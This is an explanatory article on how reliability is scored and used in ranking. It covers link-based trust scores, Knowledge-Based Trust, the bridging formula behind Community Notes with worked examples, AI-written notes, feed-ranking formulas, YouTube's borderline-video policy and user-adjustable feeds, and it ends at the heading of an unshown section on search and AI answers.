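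Someone can raise a page's PageRank by creating thousands of pages that link to it. This costs little more than web hosting, since software can generate the pages. Adler and colleagues describe a more elaborate attack, in which someone copies a respectable part of the network, replacing the real identities with fake ones. If the algorithm uses only the pattern of links, the copies get the same scores as the originals.

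TrustRank makes it harder to raise a page's score with a network of fake pages. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed that experts first check a small set of "seed" pages. The calculation then resembles PageRank, except that the 0.15 share goes only to the seeds. Trust flows outwards along their links, so a network of fake pages gets no trust unless a page with some trust links to it. According to Search Engine Watch's *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, a seed set of fewer than 200 sites was enough to filter spam from a significant fraction of the web.

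An attacker now needs a link from a trusted site. They could buy one, hack the site, or take over an expired web address that trusted sites still link to. Each of these usually takes more money or effort than generating pages, especially when trusted sites guard their links carefully. The choice of seeds also matters, because a good site far from any seed gets little trust.

Researchers have used methods similar to TrustRank, which targeted spam, to rate news sites. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) starts from outlets already known to be reliable or unreliable and estimates the reliability of others from how often outlets link to one another. This can work because outlets tend to link to others like themselves. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) found that reliable and unreliable news sites largely formed separate clusters.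 The pattern is weaker when sites are connected because people shared them in the same chats. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.22 between the reliability of sites connected this way.

### Scoring sites by the facts they state

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues tried to measure accuracy more directly. They used software to extract 2.8 billion simple facts from the web, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". A site's score is the estimated probability that a fact it states is correct.

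The method has to work out which facts are true and which sites are accurate at the same time. It starts by giving each site a default accuracy, or one based on a database of known facts. Every site that states a fact then casts a vote for it, with more accurate sites getting more weight:

vote = ln(number of possible wrong answers × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

In the researchers' example, four pages list Obama's nationality as American and two list it as Kenyan. If each page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page's vote has a weight of 2.7. American totals 10.8 and Kenyan totals 5.4, which the model converts into probabilities of 99.5% and 0.4%. The model then resets each site's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states and repeats the calculation with the new accuracies.

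The extraction software makes many more mistakes than the websites do. In the same example, five extraction programs together reported "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, because the worst programs had misread several pages. The model also estimates how reliable each program is, so that the software's errors don't lower a site's score.

Dong and colleagues could score 5.6 million of the 26 million websites in their data. They checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 to be trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method found accurate sites that few people link to. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for factual accuracy.

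This would help an accurate but obscure site, though perhaps not the *Courier*. A local newspaper mostly reports new events that no other site mentions, so there is little to compare its facts with. The method also can't assess an argument, or a misleading story that contains only true statements.

Knowledge-Based Trust may be the easiest of these signals to fake. A site could copy thousands of correct birth dates and capital cities from Wikipedia, earn a high score, and publish false stories in ordinary prose that the software can't turn into simple facts. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that copied and trivial facts are both problems. Twelve of the 100 sites they checked by hand had too few non-trivial facts, including a Hindi film site that mostly stated that its films were in Hindi.

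An attacker could also try to change which claims the model rates as true. In the Obama example, three more pages saying "Kenya" would give that answer a probability of about 94%, if the model rated them as accurate as the others. Overturning a well-documented fact would take many more fake pages, and starting the calculation from a database of known facts would help to protect it. For an obscure or recent claim, a few fake pages might be enough. The calculation treats the pages as independent, and detecting copies across billions of pages was still an unsolved problem when the paper appeared.

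## Ranking by agreement between people who usually disagree

Audience diversity measures who visits an outlet, but people also visit sites they distrust. Bridging-based ranking uses people's opinions instead, favouring content that gets good ratings from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, where X's users write and rate short corrections to misleading posts.

Bridging is an automated process similar to Wikipedia's consensus, since in both systems one side isn't supposed to win just by outnumbering the other. But Wikipedia's editors have to argue until they settle on one text, and politically mixed teams seem to write better articles. Community Notes raters vote separately. They can't fix a clumsy sentence in someone else's note or talk an opponent into a compromise, so the algorithm can only find agreement that already exists. Researchers have tried using a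 language model to merge the competing notes on a post into one "supernote" (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*), but the original writers still don't have to settle their differences.

### From a proposed note to a published one

Twitter, now X, began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a simple majority of raters decided whether a note appeared. The platform switched to bridging on 28 February 2022 and announced the change to raters in a banner, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

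Suppose a post says that Port Ellery's polling stations will close two hours early. A contributor (a user who has joined the programme) writes a note with the correct time and a link to the election office. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A model then looks for the values that best predict all the ratings in the system:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

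- μ is the general mean, or how readily contributors as a whole rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency compared with other raters.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness, which decides whether X shows it.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The model infers raters' viewpoints only from who has agreed with whom in the past. In practice, the values it assigns to these viewpoints follow politics closely, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones, according to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

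The model also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint. It therefore tends to attribute a note's good ratings to a shared viewpoint when one could explain them. The main test for publication is a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5.

The table shows two notes with invented ratings. To keep the arithmetic short, the general mean is 0.2, every rater's leniency is 0, and every rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or 1.

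| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 8 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 8 of 10 | 16 of 16 |
| Overall share who found it helpful | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | 0 | 0.51 |
| Note's helpfulness (i_n) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Passes the main test? | Yes | No |

Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on helpfulness has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero. Note A's average rating is 0.8, which is 0.6 above the general mean, so its helpfulness is 0.6 × 20 ÷ (20 + 9), or 0.41.

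For note B, the model first subtracts the part of the ratings that viewpoint explains, which is 0.51 for each of the 16 right-leaning raters and −0.51 for each of the four left-leaning ones, or 0.31 on average. This leaves 0.29, and 0.29 × 20 ÷ 29 is 0.20. The formula then predicts a rating of 0.91 from right-leaning raters and −0.11 from left-leaning ones, close to the 1s and 0s they gave. A majority vote would have published both notes.

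The number of ratings matters too. If only ten people had rated note A, again with 80% approval on each side, its helpfulness score would be 0.32 and it would have to wait for more ratings. Even mild approval can lower a note's score. With its original ratings, note A scores 0.414, but one more rating of "somewhat helpful" from someone with no leaning either way would reduce that to 0.410.

X repeats the calculation every hour, for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. A note can gain or lose its place under a post during its first two weeks, after which X locks the decision. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

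### How well the notes work

According to Laprevotte's data, X published 10.7% of the notes that contributors proposed between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Most of the rest never get a decision. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a study of X in which 87.7% of notes proposed up to January 2025 still needed more ratings.

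Many of those notes may be good enough to publish. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main model and looked at 529,847 waiting notes that failed only on helpfulness. About a third had ratings that would have got them published if more people had rated them the same way. But among those that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong as that for five notes X has already published, and its opposition is no stronger than theirs. In a replay of X's data, this rule added 35,945 notes. Randomly chosen raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published (85.8% of ratings were favourable, compared with 86.5%). However, organised groups could get notes published more easily. Five established accounts could get 17.7% of their target notes published,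 up from 4.0%.

The notes that do appear seem mostly accurate, at least on medical subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues in which medical professionals judged about 97% of the notes they checked on COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Notes also depend heavily on professional work. The Oversight Board cites research that found fact-checking organisations among the sources cited most often in published notes. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore also make its notes worse.

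Once a note appears on a post, it reduces the post's spread. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts and another that found 62% less spread on average. But notes on X took an average of 26 hours to appear in one study the Oversight Board cites, and 65.7 hours in another. Laprevotte cites evidence that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by then. If a false post would have drawn 1,000 reposts, 800 of them before the note, halving the remaining 200 would prevent only 100. This helps explain why another study Laprevotte cites found that introducing notes did little to reduce engagement with misinformation across the platform.

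Coverage is worst when false claims most need a quick correction. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in England, five prominent accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note, according to research the Oversight Board cites. NewsGuard found that the vast majority of the false claims it examined on X about the 2026 US midterm elections had no note, including some that Elon Musk had promoted (*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

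### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers' AI programs propose notes, while humans still do all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) sets out this division of labour. A program must first pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its record. It can submit 50 notes a day if the share of its notes that raters find helpful exceeds the share they reject by ten percentage points, and 500 a day if the gap is 20 points.

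The most productive AI writer belongs to X. In June 2026 it proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X published, while its notes received only 22% of raters' votes, according to Miller and colleagues. Of the posts that had a published note, 42% had proposals only from AI and 30% only from humans, so AI and humans each cover posts that the other misses. The number of notes published per day rose 86% in the year after AI began writing notes.

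Li and Bakker tested their own AI note writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI's notes on average, though the advantage was smallest among raters on the right. X nevertheless published 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI could see a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's average helpfulness score was 0.21 and the humans' was 0.18.

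These results measure approval, and X also designed its writer to win approval. X trained one of the writer's models on what raters had found helpful before. Other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to accept, and after as few as three ratings the program can delete a note that looks likely to fail. An accurate correction that would split raters along political lines may therefore never reach many of them.

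DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI accounts that dominate Community Notes. Raters can reject what those accounts write, but X's models now strongly influence which corrections raters see. The Oversight Board adds that AI writers trained on similar data could make notes more alike and crowd out minority perspectives.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

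Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's published algorithm as its starting point. TikTok, which calls its version Footnotes, and YouTube have tested similar systems. Meta told the Oversight Board that it did not plan to let AI programs submit notes.

A note on Meta's platforms adds information to a post but has no effect on how widely the post spreads. Under the fact-checking programme that notes replaced in the United States, Meta could demote a post that fact-checkers had rated false and stop recommending it. Notes can also cover politicians' speech, which the fact-checking programme exempted. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes did appear on politicians' posts in the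 2026 midterms, though many of the notes did not work as fact-checks.

Meta says it now labels twice as many US posts a day with Community Notes as it did with fact-checkers, but the notes are often on different posts from those that fact-checkers choose. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that among Instagram posts fact-checked since April 2025 by the US bureau of the news agency AFP, only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme was newer and needed time.

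In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. By then it had more than 1.4 million contributors in the United States and about 50,000 notes, or one for every 28 contributors. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, suggests that contributors whose notes are rarely published may lose interest. The Oversight Board has urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

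### From notes to whole posts

Community Notes uses bridging to choose corrections, but a platform could also use it to order the feed. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) proposed this as a way to reduce division. Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* explains that the aim is for opposing groups to understand and respect each other without having to believe the same things. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that ranking more by bridging means ranking less by engagement, but they consider it an open question how far the two goals conflict.

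The same idea could apply to ratings of outlets. Pennycook and Rand's balanced rating treats an outlet that Democrats rate 4 and Republicans rate 2 the same as one that both rate 3. A bridging rule could use the lower of the two ratings, which would put the second outlet ahead by 3 to 2. This would favour outlets that both parties accept, but one party could push an accurate outlet down by distrusting it. One arm of *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a set of field experiments, scored posts by the lower of the two parties' ratings, which a language model predicted.

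X began a small trial on whole posts in June 2025. When early likes suggested that a post might appeal to people with different views, the app asked some Community Notes contributors to rate it and say why they liked it, for example because it was funny or brought people together on a divisive subject, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Social Media Today reported that X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach during the trial but might later help it highlight such posts. None of the main ranking weights that X published in August 2026 rewards agreement across viewpoints.

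Ranking posts this way is harder than choosing notes. A note needs about ten ratings before X will publish it, but a platform has to rank posts before it can collect that many, so it would have to predict the ratings or rely on signals such as likes. People on both sides may like a video of a dog rescue, but its high score wouldn't be evidence that whoever posted it is reliable. If the platform ranked everything on one scale, such videos could push accurate political reporting further down the feed.

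### When agreement and accuracy differ

The Community Notes formula does not measure whether a note is true. If note B accurately corrected a false claim by a left-leaning politician, its helpfulness would still be 0.20. Cases like this seem to be common. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts for which contributors had proposed accurate notes, which found that X never showed those notes on 74% of the posts. It also cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished and that about half of notes were on "soft news" such as lifestyle and culture.

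Bridging also has trouble with statements that are true but one-sided. Suppose a post says that crime in Port Ellery rose 10% last year. This is correct, but crime had fallen 40% over the previous five years. The mayor's opponents might like the post, and the mayor's supporters might like a note mentioning the earlier fall. Readers need both facts, but each may get too little support from the other side. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors could put both in the same paragraph if reliable sources reported them.

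The lack of a note is therefore poor evidence that a post is true. A published note is better evidence for what it says, because the writer had to persuade people on both sides and, on Meta's platforms, include a supporting link. But the note can still be wrong if both sides share a mistake. If most people in Port Ellery wrongly believed that the polls closed at eight, note A could give that time and still score 0.41. A Wikipedia editor could remove the claim by showing that the cited source didn't support it, even if most readers believed it. Community Notes raters can also check the link, but the algorithm counts their votes the same whether or not they do.

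Shared prejudice can have the same effect as shared error. The Oversight Board warns that two large groups who disagree about most things might both dislike a minority, and their agreement could get a harmful note about that minority published. Organisations from South Asia gave the board some evidence of majority groups dominating notes in India, where political divisions involve religion, caste, language and ethnicity. The board says it is hard to know how general the problem is.

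X's algorithm is poorly suited to such places because it puts everyone on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X does this "to avoid overfitting" (a more complex model might fit chance patterns in the data) and expects to add dimensions as it collects more data. The line also need not be political. An expert told the Oversight Board that if contributors in some country divided mainly over a football star, the algorithm would learn to bridge that division instead.

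Better prediction wouldn't necessarily solve these problems. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes a change to the algorithm that reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.73%, but a model can predict ratings well even when the raters are wrong. Experts told the Oversight Board that an algorithm could take several divisions between people into account at once. That would give minorities more protection if enough of them took part, but each note would then need support from more groups, and X already publishes only about one in ten notes.

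## Adding reliability to a feed's ranking formula

To build a reliability score into a feed's ranking, a platform can add the score to predicted engagement, multiply the two, stop recommending anything below a minimum score, or insert a few items from a vetted list. These designs differ in how they affect junk news, new outlets, and posts that make no factual claim, such as a photo of someone's dog.

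### Four designs and two posts

Suppose two posts about hospital waiting times compete for the same place in a feed. Post A links to a careful newspaper report and has a predicted engagement of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.9. Post B links to a junk site and has a predicted engagement of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.2. Ranking by engagement alone puts B first.

The simplest change is to add a term to the sum:

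score = engagement + weight × reliability

| Weight on reliability | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | B |
| 0.29 | 0.661 | 0.658 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | A |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.80 | A |

A scores 0.20 lower than B on engagement and 0.7 higher on reliability, so A ranks above B once the weight on reliability exceeds 0.20 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. Facebook briefly made this kind of change after the 2020 US election, when it gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers.

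Adding reliability to the engagement score gives a reliable item the same bonus however little the user wants to see it. With a reliability weight of 0.5, a perfectly reliable article with an engagement of 0.02 scores 0.52, ahead of a post with an engagement of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.2, which scores 0.50. The weight also has to suit the scale of the engagement score. If a platform doubled all its weights on likes, replies and other actions but left the reliability weight alone, reliability would count for half as much relative to engagement.

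Multiplication avoids both problems. Engagement × reliability gives A 0.36 and B 0.12, and the dull article stays near the bottom with 0.02. B would need 4.5 times A's engagement to draw level. A platform that wanted a gentler effect could raise reliability to a power:

score = engagement × reliability^strength

A strength of 0 leaves the engagement ranking as it was, and a strength of 1 multiplies each engagement score by the post's reliability. A ranks above B once the strength passes about 0.27. However, multiplication can favor less reliable posts if engagement scores fall below zero, as they can under X's formula when a user seems likely to mute or report a post. A post with an engagement score of −0.10 would score −0.09 if its reliability were 0.9 and −0.02 if it were 0.2, so the less reliable post would rank higher.

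With a minimum, the platform uses reliability only to exclude the worst items. If the minimum were 0.3, B would drop out of recommendations and A would stay. But a site with a reliability of 0.35 could still outrank A on engagement alone. Whether a site can be recommended depends on which side of the minimum it falls, and therefore on whose ratings the platform uses.

Insertion adds items from a list of approved sources, up to a cap, without changing the engagement ranking. If the cap were three items in a feed of 35, the engagement ranking would still determine the other 32. A might appear if its newspaper was on the list, but B would lose at most three places. Researchers used insertion in the Add News trial. Platforms already insert advertisements and voting information in a similar way, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The institute also cites leaked TikTok documents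 about "heating", in which staff push a chosen video into people's feeds until it reaches a set number of views.

### When there is no score

Most posts in a general feed have no reliability score. For example, a story from the hypothetical *Port Ellery Courier*, which is still unrated, might have a predicted engagement of 0.50, compared with 0.55 for a friend's photo of a newborn.

If the platform counts a missing score as zero, addition with a weight of 0.5 leaves these two posts at 0.50 and 0.55, behind the junk site's 0.70. Multiplication gives both of them zero. The platform can fix this by measuring reliability from a neutral point:

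score = engagement + weight × (reliability − 0.5)

Posts with no reliability score get no bonus or penalty. With the same weight of 0.5, A scores 0.60, the photo 0.55, the *Courier* 0.50 and B 0.45. A still overtakes B at a weight of 0.29, because the change lowers both scores by the same amount. A formula that multiplies by reliability can be adjusted in an equivalent way by dividing reliability by 0.5 and leaving unrated posts unchanged, which puts the four posts in the same order.

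However, a neutral score for newcomers lets a junk site shed its low rating by moving to a new web address. If B's publisher did this, its reliability would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the post's score from 0.45 to 0.60, equal to A's. A platform could start new sites somewhat lower and adjust their scores as it checks their articles. Suppose it started the *Courier* at 0.4 and gave that score the weight of ten checked articles. If it then checked 20 articles and they averaged 0.85, the new score would be (10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.85) ÷ 30, or 0.70.

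With a minimum rating, the platform faces a harsher choice. If it excludes unrated sites, the *Courier* can't find new readers through recommendations, but if it admits them, it also admits any junk site with a new address. Insertion does the *Courier* little harm but doesn't help it either, because an unknown newspaper is unlikely to be on the list.

A baby photo shouldn't have a reliability score, but software can't always tell which posts make a factual claim. A meme can carry a false statistic, and if jokes were exempt, some people would present false claims as jokes. A platform can instead vary the weight it gives reliability by subject, which is roughly what YouTube does.

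### YouTube's authoritative and borderline videos

In *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019), YouTube says that relevance, newness and popularity are the most helpful signals for music and entertainment, but that the quality of the information matters much more than engagement for news, science and history.

YouTube pays outside evaluators to judge a sample of videos under public guidelines. Each sampled video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on videos about medical treatments. YouTube then trains models to imitate these judgements and applies them to every video on the site.

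The evaluators judge how authoritative a video is by considering whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise the subject needs, and the reputation of the speaker and the channel. This combines an item rating with a source rating. YouTube explained in 2021 that the higher a news or information video scores, the more it promotes the video. It didn't give a formula, so outsiders can't tell whether it adds the score, multiplies by it or does something more complicated.

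"Borderline" videos come close to breaking YouTube's rules without violating them. They include conspiracy theories and false medical claims, such as that orange juice can cure cancer. Evaluators consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, so the label covers more than reliability. By early 2022, YouTube did not proactively recommend borderline videos to anyone who hadn't subscribed to the channel. This sets a minimum standard for recommendations but exempts people who have chosen the source. The videos remain available in search. When YouTube announced the policy in January 2019, it expected it to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site.

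By autumn 2019, Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This figure compares two periods and doesn't come from a controlled experiment. It excludes viewing that began with a search or a link from another site, and presumably also excludes borderline videos that YouTube's own models failed to identify.

YouTube's idea of authority also differs from Wikipedia's idea of reliability. In 2019, YouTube named CNN, Fox News, *The Guardian*, India Today and the Brazilian broadcaster Jovem Pan as examples of authoritative news sources. Wikipedia's editors now rate Fox News as generally unreliable on politics. If YouTube used those ratings, Fox News, one of the largest American news channels, would lose its advantage on political subjects.

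### What platforms found when they ranked by quality

Staff from seven large platforms discussed such changes at a workshop with academics. Cunningham and colleagues reported the results in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They use "quality" for any score that rates how good or bad an item is regardless of who sees it, including scores for spam, nudity and clickbait, so the results apply only indirectly to reliability.

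Most platforms already give quality scores substantial weight. Facebook has used professional ratings, fact-checkers' labels, the amount of traffic a website gets from elsewhere and a score similar to PageRank. When researchers switched some users to a chronological feed in 2020, the share of untrustworthy content they saw rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The switch removed the quality scores along with the engagement predictions, which may explain the increase.

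Quality scores can reduce engagement at first, but it can recover later. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, and the biggest differences came from dropping its penalties for clickbait and for sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts than other users. After two years, they were less active. At YouTube, demoting "trashy" or tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

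Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would probably have produced unfavorable results for both sets of quality scores. Longer tests are expensive, and a platform would need many of them to find the best weight for each signal.

These results don't necessarily mean that ranking by reliability would help a platform keep its users. Clickbait disappoints the people who click on it, so they have a reason to leave a platform that shows them a lot of it. But a false story may satisfy its readers completely. YouTube acknowledges that some viewers may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. A platform that demotes those videos may lose some of these viewers for good, so it would need a reason other than keeping users to demote them.

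How much engagement a feed loses by favoring reliable content also depends on how engaging unreliable content is. Many workshop participants had found that high-quality items got less engagement, and several said the pattern was stronger for politics and health. YouTube said in 2021 that it had no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average. It noted that flat-earth videos outnumber those saying the Earth is round but get far fewer views each. But recommendations drive much of YouTube's viewing, so some of the difference could come from YouTube having demoted such videos.

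Both accounts could be true, since most bad videos may attract hardly anyone while a few attract huge audiences. An internal Facebook analysis found that posts with very high reach were less likely than average to be ones users considered "good for the world". Between 60% and 80% of the most-viewed posts and links that Facebook listed in 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks, such as whether the account was anonymous or had copied its material. If the problem lies mainly with a few very popular items, a platform could concentrate on checking those.

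Platforms can also reduce misinformation without scoring reliability. In 2021 Facebook stopped using how likely users seemed to comment on or share a political post as a reason to promote it. In a 15-day test in 2020, it ranked political posts partly by whether users would say they were "worth your time", which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

### News organisations and public broadcasters

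A news organisation that recommends only its own stories has checked them before publication, so it has in effect already applied a minimum reliability. If every story has a reliability of about 0.9, adding reliability to the ranking score or multiplying the score by it barely changes their order. The editors still have to decide which stories matter most and how far each reader's tastes should influence what that reader sees.

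Swedish Radio, a public broadcaster, has editors score its news stories and uses the scores to order them. This is like adding a term to the ranking formula, except that the scores reflect editorial judgement instead of reliability. It works for a broadcaster because someone on the staff has handled every story, which isn't possible on a large social network.

The BBC and Germany's ZDF also recommend programmes and stories to their audiences. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, worked with the BBC on the project behind *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022). The report draws on interviews with 11 BBC staff and with representatives of six other European public broadcasters. It found that the broadcasters cared less than commercial companies about maximising the time people spend on a service. They wanted to reach a wider range of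 people and be useful to everyone.

Turning these aims into a ranking was much harder. Staff repeatedly complained of poor and inconsistent metadata, the labels that describe what a programme is about. Without good labels, a system can't easily produce a varied list, whereas clicks are available for every item. The broadcasters also struggled to measure whether their recommendations benefited society. Nearly all the teams believed that audiences wanted personalisation, but the institute found little public evidence for this. It warned that public broadcasters could end up copying their commercial competitors. (In 2026 the UK government consulted on making their news easier to find on YouTube and TikTok, and YouTube objected that this could push down other creators' videos, according to Sood (2026), in *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm*.)

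Combining editors' choices with an algorithm seems to work reasonably well. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) tested a mixture of the two on a large Norwegian news site. Even modest personalisation led readers to click on more of the stories they saw and to find them with less effort. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) studied over 1,200 readers of a Dutch news publisher, whose recommender led people to read a wider variety of articles than the editors' ranking did. Re-ranking the recommendations to favour articles the editors considered "dynamic" did not reduce the recommender's accuracy.

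Algorithms don't always widen the choice of news, however. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared two sections of the Apple News app over two months. The section edited by humans drew on a more diverse set of sources and had more stories about policy and international events, while the algorithmic section had more about celebrities and entertainment. The results may differ from those of the Dutch system because that system worked with one publisher's articles, while Apple's algorithm chose from many publishers and seemed to personalise very little.

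Vetting a pool of stories also doesn't show which ones are important. POPROX, a research project that sends people personalised newsletters, takes its articles from the Associated Press and relies on the agency's editorial standards. According to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), the project could not rely fully on the agency's editors to identify the top news, so it would need an algorithm for that too.

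### A human editor against an algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024) compared a human editor with a personalised algorithm in an experiment on a large German news site from December 2017 to April 2018. The editor chose the first three articles on the homepage for everyone. On randomly selected visits, the algorithm could replace the fourth.

The algorithm attracted more clicks than the editor overall, but only when it had enough data about the reader. Data about the individual helped far more than data about readers in general. According to MIT IDE, a research group that studies the digital economy, more data helped less after about 50 visits, so even a medium-sized publisher could collect most of what it needed from its regular readers.

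*The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen), an earlier version of the study, reports that the editor did better with breaking news and with readers about whom the site had little data. The algorithm had no data on how people responded to a new story, whereas an editor could recognise its importance immediately. A social network has the same difficulty with new posts, and during a breaking story it could give more weight to editors or source ratings until it had better evidence.

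Personalisation also narrowed the range of subjects that people read. Apart from this, the experiment measured engagement, not how well informed people were. The editor and the algorithm both chose from the same outlet's articles, so the results don't show which would be better at keeping unreliable stories out. They also don't show what would happen if the algorithm ran the whole homepage, because it controlled only the fourth position.

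### Letting users set the weights

A platform can let users change the weights instead of choosing one formula for everybody. In September 2026, Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write the workshop report, and Renée DiResta introduced MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky. Stray (2026) reported in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that more than 60,000 people were already using it each day.

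MySky's settings follow the usual stages of a recommender system. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows a panel in which 30% of candidate posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from popular posts. Users can change these shares and choose how far back the system looks for posts.

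Users can then set how much weight the ranking gives to engaging posts and to constructive ones. The two weights are equal by default. The constructiveness score rises with signs of reasoning, personal experience, curiosity and respect, and falls with scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*). The score builds on text classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Users can also set how much politics appears, and a separate panel shows why each post is in the feed.

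The panel has no control for reliability, and constructiveness is a poor substitute. Suppose post B scores 0.8 for constructiveness because it presents its false claim politely and with a personal story, while post A's dry summary scores 0.5. If MySky averages the two scores by default, B gets 0.70 and A gets 0.45.

MySky's developers intend the feed to be informative and trustworthy, according to Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*. The software could include a reliability score, since it combines separate signals with adjustable weights and anyone can reuse the code. AT Protocol's *MySky* says that running the full system costs thousands of dollars a month, mostly because it has to process every post on the network, so the developers offer other feed builders a shared service. A builder who added a reliability slider would still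 have to decide whose ratings to use.

Few people are likely to move such a slider. On most of the platforms at the workshop, no more than a few percent of users used any ranking control apart from following accounts. One platform had increased the use of its controls by up to tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them. MySky's users are unusual because they looked for an alternative feed. The people who read the most junk news may also be the least inclined to reduce the amount they see.

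A setting can reach far more users when it is on by default. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* quotes an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn it on, 0.72% did so. When it was on from the start, 35% left it on. If people treated a reliability setting the same way, turning it on by default would reach almost 50 times as many users as making it opt-in, and anyone who disliked it could still turn it off.

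Newer tools reduce the effort by letting people describe the feed they want. Bonsai, a research system that works with Bluesky, builds a feed from a request in plain English, though one of its developers accepts in Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* that not everyone is ready to put in the effort. Attie, an app unveiled in March 2026 by Bluesky's former chief executive Jay Graber, does something similar with Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). Meta lets users opt in or out of topics, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026). Such a system can easily show someone less football. But if someone asks for "news I can trust", the language model has to use a source of reliability ratings or assess reliability itself, and the user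 may not know which it has done.

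## Reliable sources in search results and AI answers

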